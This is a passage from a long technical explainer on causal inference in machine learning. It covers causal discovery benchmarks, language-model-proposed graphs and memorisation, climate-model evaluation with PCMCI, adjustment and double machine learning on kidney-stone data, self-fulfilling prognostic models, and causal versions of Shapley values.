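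PC beats chance by more than its score suggests, because the control scores well partly by proposing so many arrows. In the 100 scenarios based on real-world operations, such as hospital care and water supply, 43 per cent of PC's arrows were correct, compared with 40 per cent of LiNGAM's and 20 per cent of the control's. However, PC found only 27 per cent of the true arrows, and LiNGAM 14 per cent. Many of the SCMs broke LiNGAM's assumptions, and it did best relative to other methods where effects were linear.

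FoundCause, a neural network pretrained on large numbers of causal systems, had the highest average, 0.59. On 13 real datasets with published graphs, its score fell to 0.21, about the same as the control. Another pretrained network, CDFM, scored highest on those datasets, with 0.39. Li and colleagues warn that a pretrained network can score well because the test resembles its training data. Adding records beyond about 2,000 rows did not improve most methods.

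### Graphs proposed by language models

A language model can propose a causal graph from the variable names alone. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) notes that language models use background knowledge to answer questions about pairs of variables, and that their answers are well above chance. A language model's graph, like an expert's, therefore comes from background knowledge, unless someone also has the model run tests on data.

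Srivastava and colleagues asked a language model to list each variable's direct effects in two causal graphs of similar size. This method reached an F1 of 0.93 on Asia, a textbook network about lung disease, and 0.54 on the new Alzheimer's graph. When they gave the PC algorithm the language model's graph as a starting point, the F1 was 0.67.

Memorization explains at least some of the gap. Models such as GPT-4 could list all 37 variables in Alarm, a patient-monitoring network, when given only its name, which medical reasoning alone could not produce. They also reproduced every arrow in Asia when given its variables. The models scored zero on the same tests for four recently published graphs. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano, a newer but small model, reproduced Asia almost perfectly but little or nothing of four other networks, including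 Alarm.

Some evidence suggests that memorisation is less of a problem for methods that combine language models with data. *DMCD* (2026) probed the language model used in one such method and found no sign that it had memorised the test graphs. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) disguised the variables' names and found that combining the two sources brought no larger gains on networks that were easier to recognise, although a language model rated how recognisable they were. Memorisation therefore casts most doubt on high scores that a language model earns alone on famous graphs.

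A low score can also mislead. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) points out that published graphs reflect their makers' choices about detail, so an arrow that one omits is not necessarily wrong. The 0.54 for the Alzheimer's graph measures agreement with five specialists who disagreed among themselves. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models have far more medical knowledge. They are also more likely to have been trained on the published graphs, so a fair test needs a graph newer than the model. Even a model with perfect recall of the medical literature would miss local facts, such as one hospital's practice of sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care.

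### Causal networks in climate science

Climate models are physical simulations, and scientists usually judge them by whether quantities such as average rainfall match observations. But *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that a wrong model can match these statistics as well as a right one. Climate scientists, like someone auditing a neural network, must therefore ask whether the system gets the right answer for the right reason.

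In a time series, causes come before effects, so the direction of a link between an earlier and a later value is clear. But links are hard to identify because a region's air pressure today closely resembles yesterday's, and two slowly changing series can drift together for weeks without any connection. An older method, Granger causality, tests whether one variable's past helps to predict another after accounting for every other variable's past. With many variables, it requires too many estimates and misses real links.

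PCMCI deals with this in two steps. For each variable, it starts with all earlier values as possible causes and runs a version of PC to discard the irrelevant ones, which usually leaves only a few. It then tests every possible link again, holding fixed the remaining causes of both the later value and the earlier one. This removes the effect of each series' dependence on its own past. PCMCI+ extends the method to links within a single time step.

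Nowack, Runge and colleagues (2020), in *Causal networks for climate model evaluation and constrained projections*, applied PCMCI to air pressure at sea level. They reduced the global data to 50 regional patterns, averaged them over three days, and looked for links with delays of up to ten steps, or 30 days. Of the 50 × 49 × 10 = 24,500 possible links between different patterns, they kept the 400 to 500 most significant. They did this for 20 climate models and for a reconstruction of the weather from 1948 to 2017, then compared each model's network with the reconstruction's network using a version of the F1 score.

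The networks were distinctive enough to identify a model. Networks from runs of the same model matched each other best, and those from four models built on the British Met Office's HadGEM formed a clear group. Models whose networks were closer to the observed one reproduced rainfall over land better, with a correlation of 0.7 worldwide and in North America, 0.6 in East Asia and 0.5 in Africa and South Asia. The correlation was not significant in Australia or Indonesia. Leaving out closely related models did not change the result, and simpler measures of how well a model reproduces storm tracks generally gave weaker correlations.

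PCMCI's assumptions are doubtful here. For example, the variables did not include sea temperature, which could drive pressure in two regions at once. The failure of PCMCI+ in the wind tunnel is another reason not to treat every link as causal. But Nowack and colleagues analysed the simulations and the observations in the same way, so a hidden common cause that creates a false link in the real weather should create the same link in a good model. The comparison can be useful, then, even if some links are not causal. The correlation with rainfall supports using the network to judge a model's quality, but it cannot confirm that any particular link is causal.

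They also found that, under a high-emissions scenario, the models with the most realistic networks projected that rainfall over land would change by 0 to 0.1 millimetres a day by the second half of this century. A model's skill at reproducing past rainfall was unrelated to its projection. The link between a model's network and its projection could help narrow the range of projections, but it rests on a curve fitted to 20 models, some of which share code, and the researchers say it needs checking on newer ones.

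### Signs of a bad graph

A few checks can expose a bad graph before anyone relies on it. The easiest is to draw new samples from the same records, run the algorithm on each, and count how often each arrow appears. An arrow that flips or vanishes from one sample to the next is mostly noise. An arrow that appears every time can still be wrong, because bias in the data collection affects every sample equally, as it would have in the chest X-rays. Another check is to change the units, for example by measuring breakfast in ounces instead of grams, and run the algorithm again. If the graph changes, it is unreliable, because the choice of units has no effect on the patient.

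Anyone can also test the independences that a graph implies, including a graph drawn by experts. C → G ← Y implies that breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, so if diabetic patients in the records eat smaller breakfasts, an arrow or a common cause is missing. With many variables and thousands of records, some tests will fail for trivial reasons, so the size of a failure matters more than whether one occurs. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so these tests can't reveal errors in it.

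The most demanding check is to predict what an intervention will do and then carry it out. The chain and the fork are Markov equivalent, so they pass the same independence tests, but the chain predicts that patients given a bigger breakfast will receive more insulin, while the fork predicts no change. If a clinic serves 60 grams to randomly chosen patients and their readings rise by 5 instead of the predicted 24, the result is consistent with the arrow from breakfast to glucose but not with the coefficient of 0.4. If the readings don't rise at all, the arrow is also in doubt.

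## Estimating what an intervention would change

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, but a doctor choosing between two treatments also needs to know by how much. She can sometimes work this out from existing records if she trusts the graph. The effect is identifiable when the records and the assumptions together are consistent with only one value for it.

### Kidney stones and the adjustment formula

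*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986) reports how well several treatments for kidney stones worked. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B was percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back. Treatment counted as successful if, three months later, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 millimetres.

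| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B with both small and large stones, yet B did better overall. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It happened because large stones are harder to treat and doctors usually chose A for them, which makes stone size a confounder. Three-quarters of A's patients had large stones, compared with 23 per cent of B's.

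Let Z be stone size, X the treatment and Y success. The graph has arrows from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y, so the probability of any combination in the records is a product of three factors:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z)

The intervention do(X = x) removes the arrow from Z to X, so the middle factor drops out. The other two stay as they were, because choosing a treatment from outside changes neither the patients' stones nor how well a treatment works on a stone of a given size. Adding up over stone sizes gives the adjustment formula:

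P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σz P(Y | X = x, z) × P(z)

The ordinary success rate is the same sum weighted by P(z | x). Adjustment replaces each treatment's own mix of stone sizes with the mix among all 700 patients, which is 51 per cent small and 49 per cent large.

- Treatment A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 83.3 per cent
- Treatment B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 77.9 per cent

*Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same reweighting and also finds that A is better. But A's lead is 5.4 points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6.6 points. The margin is wide because only 80 patients with large stones received B, so the adjustment removes B's apparent advantage but doesn't prove that A is superior.

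*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) states the two conditions that such a calculation needs. There must be no hidden confounder, and every kind of patient must have some chance of getting each treatment, a condition called positivity. If doctors had used A for every large stone, the records would contain no success rate for B on large stones to put into the formula. A hospital that sends nearly all its asthmatic pneumonia patients to intensive care comes close to violating positivity.

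### Variables to leave out

Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. In the clinic where a nurse chooses the insulin dose from the glucose reading, a bigger breakfast increases the dose only by raising the reading. An analyst who adjusted for the reading would therefore conclude that breakfast has no effect on the dose. The reading is a mediator, a variable through which the cause being studied affects the outcome.

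People make the same mistake when they change only the breakfast entry in the glucose predictor to see what eating would do. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) proposes modelling each variable from its direct causes and passing the change along the causal graph, one variable at a time.

Adjusting for a collider can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose an analyst estimates the effect of breakfast on diabetes and uses the glucose reading as Z in the adjustment formula. She would calculate that about 57 per cent of patients would have diabetes if everyone fasted and 17 per cent if everyone ate 60 grams of carbohydrate, when the true figure is 15 per cent in both cases. Her arithmetic would be correct, but she would be mistaking an association created by holding the reading fixed for an effect of breakfast.

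Pearl's back-door criterion covers all these cases. It allows a set of variables for adjustment if two things are true:

1. The set contains nothing that the treatment affects.
2. The set blocks every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. A path is blocked if the set includes a variable on it that is not a collider, or if the path has a collider and the set leaves out both the collider and everything the collider affects.

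For kidney stones, stone size alone meets the criterion. For breakfast and diabetes, the empty set does.

It may still be possible to identify the effect if nobody recorded the confounder. An instrumental variable changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no cause with the outcome. The surgeon on duty might be one, if surgeons prefer different operations but are equally skilled. Front-door adjustment uses a measured mediator that carries the whole effect and has no hidden confounders. Pearl's do-calculus is a more general method, with three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(). If the rules cannot turn an effect into a quantity that can be computed from the records, the graph and the records do not identify the effect.

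### Assigning treatments at random

A randomised experiment removes the arrow from stone size to treatment by letting chance decide which operation each patient gets. Researchers enrol patients who could reasonably have either operation, follow both groups for the same time, and then compare their success rates. They keep patients who switched treatments in their original groups, because the sickest may be the most likely to switch, and moving them would bring confounding back.

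A coin toss doesn't depend on anything about the patient, so on average the two groups have the same mix of stone sizes and of every other characteristic, including unmeasured ones. The difference in success rates then estimates the effect without any adjustment.

However, trials have to be large. If the true success rates were 83.3 and 77.9 per cent, a trial would need about 850 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Patients who agree to take part may also differ from those a doctor sees every day. No ethics committee would approve some experiments, such as sending home asthmatic patients with pneumonia.

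### Double machine learning

Adjusting for stone size takes a table with four cells. If an analyst also had to adjust for age, weight and fifty laboratory results, most cells would be empty. Double machine learning, which the economist Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the table with predictive models.

1. Choose the variables to adjust for, using the graph.
2. Split the records into parts, say five, and set one part aside.
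3. On the other four, train one model to predict the treatment from the chosen variables and another to predict the outcome from them.
4. For each patient in the part set aside, subtract the predicted treatment from the actual treatment and the predicted outcome from the actual outcome.
5. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then fit a line that predicts the leftover outcome from the leftover treatment. Its slope is the estimated effect.

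The kidney-stone data have only one variable to adjust for, so this can be done by hand without splitting the data. Among patients with large stones, 77 per cent had A and 72 per cent of treatments succeeded. For a patient in this group whose treatment with A succeeded, the leftover treatment is 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 and the leftover outcome is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The line fitted to all 700 pairs has a slope of 0.054, which matches the 5.4 points from the adjustment formula. The two estimates can differ when a treatment works much better for some patients than for others, because the slope gives more weight to groups in which doctors used both treatments often. Other versions of the method avoid this.

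The method is called "double" because it uses two models. The bias in the estimated effect depends mainly on the product of their errors, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate. Splitting the records matters because a model that had memorised a patient's outcome would leave no variation in it to attribute to the treatment.

Better predictive models cannot make up for a bad choice of adjustment variables in the first step. An analyst who adjusted for the glucose reading would also wrongly conclude that breakfast prevents diabetes when using double machine learning.

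### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An analyst cannot confirm from the records that they have included every confounder. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a missing confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* applies one such test, Cornfield's inequality, to the kidney stones. Overall success rates differ by 5 percentage points between the treatments and by 16 between small and large stones, so stone size is related to success strongly enough to reverse the ranking. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the reversal also required doctors to treat small and large stones very differently.

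A fuller analysis uses both relationships. Suppose patients in good general health recover better from either operation, and doctors preferred A for them.

1. Start from the adjusted estimate, in which A leads by 5.4 points.
2. Let g be the amount by which good health raises the success rate among patients with the same treatment and stone size.
3. Let d be the difference between the share of A's patients in good health and the share of B's, again at the same stone size.
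4. If g is about the same for both treatments, the hidden confounder adds g × d to A's apparent lead.
5. Find the values that would reduce the lead to zero. For example, g = 18 points and d = 30 points would do so, since 0.18 × 0.30 = 0.054.
6. Compare these with a confounder that someone did measure. Large stones lower the success rate by about 19 points and were 52 points more common among A's patients, and 0.19 × 0.52 is about 10 points.

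So a hidden confounder a little over half as strong as stone size could account for A's entire lead. Surgeons could help judge whether one exists. If they say stone size was the main thing they considered, another confounder of that strength is unlikely. Few people would worry about a hidden confounder if step 6 had shown that it would have to be five times as strong as stone size.

### Networks trained on simulated interventions

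An analyst adjusting for confounders has dozens of estimation methods to choose from. Balazadeh and colleagues built CausalPFN, a neural network that the analyst can use instead of choosing among them. They trained it on many simulated datasets, all of which had known true effects and satisfied the two conditions for adjustment. The user specifies which column of a table is the treatment, and the network estimates the effect without further training. Across 310 tasks from standard benchmarks, it had the best average rank at estimating how effects vary between individuals.

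Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, remove the need to name a treatment. Their network estimates an effect for every input in the table at once, so that a user can rank inputs by what would happen if someone changed them. They define the feature intervention effect of an input Xᵢ as

Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

where E means the average and the units are standard deviations from the input's mean. They then divide Δᵢ by the standard deviation of the outcome. For example, raising carbohydrate from 35 to 85 grams raises the glucose reading by 20, which is about one standard deviation of the readings, so breakfast has an effect of about 1 on glucose.

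FADO was trained on random structural causal models (SCMs) from 11 families, including linear models, nonlinear models and models with hidden confounders. Each SCM generated a table of 512 rows. The true effects were calculated either exactly or by simulating the interventions. The network received only the table as input and learned to predict the effects. Training ran for 150,000 steps, with eight tables per step.

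The researchers compared FADO on five small graphs with SHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among a model's inputs. They averaged the results over 50 versions of each graph. SHAP's scores don't estimate effects, so it matters only whether they are close to zero.

| Graph | Input scored | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| X ← Z → Y | X | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
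| X → M → Y | X | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| X → M → Y | M | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Y → X | X | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| X → K ← Y | K | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Predictive and causal importance match on the first two graphs. In the chain they differ for X, which has a large effect on Y but adds nothing to a prediction once the model has M. They also differ for inputs that the outcome affects, as in the last graph, which is the glucose example with breakfast as X, diabetes as Y and the reading as K. FADO estimates all the zero effects correctly but underestimates every real effect, two of them by half.

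Flaxman and colleagues then tested many methods on 500 new SCMs in each of eight settings and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the true effects. The table shows four of the settings, each with five inputs.

| Method | Linear, non-Gaussian noise | Linear, Gaussian noise | Curved effects | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Double machine learning | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
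| LiNGAM | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| FADO | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Across the eight settings, SHAP's correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 and FADO's from 0.79 to 0.98. Correlating each input with the outcome did at least as well as SHAP in every setting. LiNGAM, the discovery algorithm that uses the shape of the noise, performed perfectly when its assumptions held but poorly otherwise.

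The comparison favours FADO because the test SCMs came from the same families as its training data. It also puts double machine learning at a disadvantage, because that method needs someone to choose a treatment and the variables to adjust for, and the researchers simply made each input the treatment in turn. They did the same with CausalPFN, adjusting for all the other inputs, including some that the "treatment" affected. CausalPFN's correlations were between 0.15 and 0.68.

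FADO's lower score with Gaussian noise reflects a limit on what any method can learn from such records. Flaxman and colleagues give an example in which X → Y and Y → X produce identical data, but the effect of X on Y is 1.2 in the first case and 0 in the second. If both are equally likely, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0.6, which is wrong in either case. With more rows, FADO converges on an average of this kind, which depends on which SCMs the researchers chose to simulate.

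FADO did much worse on a real marketing experiment. A retailer randomly chose which customers would receive an e-mail about men's merchandise and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added decoy columns, including a leaked copy of the outcome with noise, and did not tell FADO which column was the treatment. FADO estimated the e-mail's effect as −0.01, compared with +0.22 in the trial itself. It estimated the leaked copy's effect as +1.03, but the true value is zero because the copy is an effect of the outcome. The fourth small graph also tested an effect of the outcome, and FADO correctly estimated zero there.

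A similar problem appeared in the light tunnel of the Causal Chambers. FADO estimated an effect of 0.92 for a sensor that affects nothing, and 0.07 for the red light, whose measured effect is 0.52. Its uncertainty estimates did flag the sensor as doubtful, but they are generally too narrow. In the linear Gaussian setting, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect only 39 per cent of the time.

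On 124 randomised trials without decoys, FADO's estimates for the treatment column had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. CausalPFN, which is designed for a known treatment, reached 0.96. This was an easy test because random assignment had removed the confounding. The measured effect was the difference between the two groups' averages, so simple subtraction would have matched it exactly.

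CausalPFN is less accurate when adjustment is the wrong approach. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), its error was 0.21 on problems that called for back-door adjustment, 0.49 on front-door problems and 0.52 on problems that required an instrumental variable. *Do-PFN* describes a related network trained on simulated interventions from many kinds of causal structures. Its error was nearly the same on back-door problems (0.36) and front-door problems (0.37), but on the back-door problems it was much higher than CausalPFN's.

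Flaxman and colleagues say that FADO ranks inputs reliably but does not estimate the size of effects accurately. In the e-mail trial, however, FADO ranked the leaked copy first, which casts doubt on the ranking too. For now, FADO seems most useful for suggesting which inputs to test in a proper experiment, after someone has removed any column recorded after the outcome.

### When a prediction changes the treatment

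In the asthma case, past treatment distorted a model's predictions. Predictions can also change future treatment, and this can make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients predicted to live longest. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate.

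Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours, and 60 of those patients survive six months with or without it. Fast-growing tumours respond to it, so 40 of those patients survive six months with it and 20 without it.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours | 60 of 100 survive, treated | 60 of 100 survive, treated |
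| Fast tumours | 40 of 100 survive, treated | 20 of 100 survive, untreated |
| Ranking score | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model correctly learns from the old records that 60 per cent of patients with slow tumours survive, compared with 40 per cent of those with fast tumours. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50 per cent, and 20 more people die. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two tumour groups, so anyone monitoring only this score would consider the model a success.

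A hospital could also make the opposite mistake and reject a model that helps patients. For example, a model might correctly give one group a 40 per cent risk of a heart attack and another group 20 per cent. If doctors then prescribe the high-risk group a drug that halves its risk, both groups will have heart attacks at the same rate, and the model's ranking score will fall from 0.62 to 0.50, no better than chance. The hospital might withdraw the model for poor performance even though treatment guided by it had prevented 20 heart attacks for every 100 patients treated.

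Comparing predicted with actual rates is more informative. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 40 per cent survival for fast tumours when only 20 per cent of those patients survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted rates are right both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model's predicted rates must therefore be wrong before or after the hospital starts using it. Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which one yes-or-no characteristic guides treatment and the hospital had previously treated everyone or no one.

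Doctors do withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite scores meant to avoid overtreating small-cell lung cancer patients with a bad prognosis. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10 per cent. If the rule excluded stem-cell transplant recipients, their survival might get worse. ECMO could also improve enough to save them without anyone finding out.

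Retraining on new records can reinforce the error, because the records show that untreated patients died as predicted. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Without such patients, positivity fails and the records cannot show what treatment would have done.

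The radiotherapy hospital needed two survival predictions for each kind of tumour rather than one, the first under do(treat) and the second under do(do not treat). For fast tumours, survival is 40 per cent with treatment and 20 per cent without it. For slow tumours it is 60 per cent either way, so the patients to treat are those with the worse prognosis. The hospital could not have estimated survival without treatment from its own records because it had treated everyone. It would have needed a trial, or data on comparable patients from a hospital that sometimes withheld radiotherapy.

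Even a model that predicts outcomes under each treatment can do harm if doctors misread or ignore it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend testing the effect of using a model in a cluster randomised trial. Researchers randomly choose which doctors get access to the model, then compare outcomes for patients whose doctors have access with outcomes for patients whose doctors don't.

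## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

A doctor using a prediction model may see each patient's predicted risk alongside a list of the inputs that raised or lowered it. Feature attribution methods produce such lists by giving each input a share of the prediction. The most popular use Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized them in machine learning in 2017 with their method SHAP.

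### The Shapley formula

Start with the model's average prediction and reveal a patient's inputs one at a time. Each time the prediction changes, credit the change to the input just revealed. The credit depends on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. The result is the input's Shapley value, its average added contribution:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

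Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the formula for the first is

φ₁ = ½ × [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The shares always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, because every order starts at the average and ends at the prediction. An input that never changes v gets a share of zero, and two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal shares. If v is the sum of two other functions, each input's share is the sum of its shares for those two functions. Shapley values are the only shares with all four properties.

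But the properties concern v, which the model alone does not determine. The model needs a value for every input to make a prediction, so whoever computes the shares must choose what to substitute for the inputs not yet revealed. That choice can change every share, even though the model and the patient stay the same.

### Filling in the missing inputs

There are three common choices.

- Marginal Shapley values fill in the missing inputs with values from the whole population, whatever the revealed inputs are.
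- Conditional Shapley values use only cases that match the revealed inputs.
- Causal Shapley values use the values that the missing inputs would take if someone set the revealed ones from outside, so that v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) compare them on a model that uses only one of its two inputs. Suppose X1 is how summery the date is, X2 is the day's temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals as f = 2·X2. Both inputs are scaled to average zero, and on dates with X1 = x1 the average temperature is E[X2 | x1] = 0.8·x1. For a day with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.5, the model predicts 3, compared with an average prediction of 0.

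Once the temperature is known, the prediction is 3 whether or not the date is known, so v({2}) = v({1, 2}) = 3. Since v(∅) = 0, only v({1}) depends on how the missing temperature is filled in. The formula reduces to φ₁ = ½ × v({1}), and φ₂ = 3 − φ₁.

- Marginal: the average temperature over the whole year is 0, so v({1}) = 0 and the shares are (0, 3).
- Conditional: the average temperature on such dates is 0.8, so v({1}) = 1.6 and the shares are (0.8, 2.2).
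- Causal: the season affects the temperature, so setting the date also gives 1.6 and (0.8, 2.2).

The same numbers could describe a model that predicts hotel bookings from the temperature, X1, and the season, X2. Warming the air would not change the season, so v({1}) = 0 and the causal shares become (0, 3). They are also (0, 3) if a hidden common cause links the inputs. The marginal and conditional shares do not change, because neither version uses the causal graph.

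| Version | X1 causes X2 | X2 causes X1 | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Conditional | (0.8, 2.2) | (0.8, 2.2) | (0.8, 2.2) |
| Causal | (0.8, 2.2) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (1.6, 1.4) | (0, 3) | (0.8, 2.2) |

Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed the variant in the last row. It fills in missing inputs as the conditional version does, but counts only the orders that reveal causes before their effects. The season then gets the full 1.6 it contributes through the temperature, whereas the causal version gives it half. Heskes and colleagues think either version could be right for a causal chain, because people sometimes weigh several scenarios and sometimes blame the root cause.

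Restricting the orders has a drawback, which they illustrate with a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. Its average output is ½, and when it outputs 1, each switch gets a share of ¼. Adding a zero-strength arrow from one switch to the other changes nothing about the switches or the network, but the asymmetric shares become 0 and ½.

### True to the model or true to the data?

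Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones, because conditional averages are hard to compute. Other researchers then tried to approximate the conditional averages more closely. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages in the first place.

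They give an example in which f = X1, so the model ignores X2, but the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the conditional version gives X2 a share of ¼, because learning X2 reveals X1. The rule that an irrelevant input gets nothing still holds for v, which changes when X2 is revealed, but it fails for f. The result would mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the code uses.

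Their argument is causal and rests on the difference between a feature of a real object and the number someone enters for it into the algorithm. Changing that number doesn't change the other entries, even if the features are closely linked in the world. Intervening on the entries therefore gives exactly the marginal average, which can be calculated without knowing the world's causal graph.

Heskes and colleagues accept this as an account of the algorithm but want explanations that include how the features affect one another. Marginal values can only show direct effects, so they leave out the influence of a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that acts through other inputs. If an autumn day and a winter day are both 13 degrees, marginal values explain the two predictions identically, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and mild for winter.

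In the scaled units, suppose the temperature is −0.4 on both the autumn day (x1 = 0) and the winter day (x1 = −1). The model predicts −0.8 for both. The causal shares for season and temperature are (0, −0.8) in autumn and (−0.8, 0) in winter. They attribute the low winter prediction to the season, which seems to me closer to what someone who runs a bicycle-rental shop would say.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) framed the dispute as a choice between being true to the model, which means using marginal averages, and being true to the data, which means using conditional ones. It argued that the right choice depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

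Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is specified. Marginal values describe what happens when a nurse corrects the breakfast entry in the glucose predictor, while causal values describe what happens when the patient eats breakfast. Conditional values show how much learning an input's value would change the expected prediction. This is useful for deciding what to measure, but it measures association and corresponds to neither intervention.

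The marginal version can give the model combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a midsummer date with a freezing temperature. The model's output for such a day may be meaningless, but it still affects the shares. Many papers and software packages confusingly call this version "interventional". The term refers to interventions on the model's inputs, so a user who selects that option gets no information about interventions on the patient.

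### Why breakfast looks protective

The two patients with readings of 140 show what can go wrong. Suppose the slice of toast contained 20 grams of carbohydrate and the stack of pancakes 100 grams. The predictor gives the patient who ate the toast an almost 100 per cent probability of diabetes and the one who ate the pancakes a 2 per cent probability.

To find the ordinary Shapley values, Martin and Haufe set v(S) to the probability of diabetes given the inputs in S. For an ideal predictor, this is the same as the conditional version. With nothing revealed, the probability is 15 per cent. Breakfast alone leaves it there, and the reading alone raises it to 61 per cent. So for the pancake eater, in percentage points,

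φ(breakfast) = ½ × (15 − 15) + ½ × (2 − 61) ≈ −30

φ(reading) = ½ × (61 − 15) + ½ × (2 − 15) ≈ +17

The toast eater's breakfast gets a share of +19. Among patients with the same reading, breakfast's share is lower for those who ate more carbohydrate, so a chart of these shares makes a large breakfast look protective.

Breakfast is a suppressor variable. It carries no information about diabetes by itself, but it lets the predictor subtract the part of the reading that food explains. Martin and Haufe define a suppressor as an input connected to the outcome by a path that contains a collider, here the reading. The problem also arises without Shapley values, since the weight of −0.16 per gram in the predictor's log odds gives the same impression. Marginal Shapley values do too, because for a linear formula they are that weight multiplied by the input's distance from its average.

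Suppression can also make a real effect look reversed. In a second simulated example from Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and high body mass index and diabetes each raise the current glucose reading and the average blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values give a high body mass index a negative share because the two blood sugar measurements are colliders.

Scoring each input alone would avoid this, since breakfast and diabetes are unrelated until the reading is held fixed, but it would miss inputs that matter only in combination. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of an outcome that is the product of two variables, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. Neither variable alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it.

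Martin and Haufe's solution, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), keeps the combinations but treats the input under study differently from the others, which they call its context. The input is observed, while the context is set from outside:

I(Xⱼ) = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

They average these differences with the usual Shapley weights. When the reading is the context for breakfast, the calculation covers patients whose reading a nurse has forced to 140. What these patients ate is unrelated to whether they have diabetes, so breakfast gets zero. In general, an intervention removes the arrows into the context variables, so none of them can act as a collider. When breakfast is the context for the reading, nothing changes, because setting breakfast is equivalent to observing it.

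| Share, in percentage points | Toast | Pancakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley: breakfast | +19 | −30 |
| Ordinary Shapley: reading | +66 | +17 |
| cc-Shapley: breakfast | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley: reading | +66 | +17 |
| Asymmetric: breakfast | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric: reading | +85 | −13 |
| Prediction minus average | +85 | −13 |

The cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the prediction, as Martin and Haufe acknowledge. The pancake eater has a risk 13 points below average, but her only non-zero share is +17. Anyone who read that as a breakdown of her prediction would conclude that she was at high risk.

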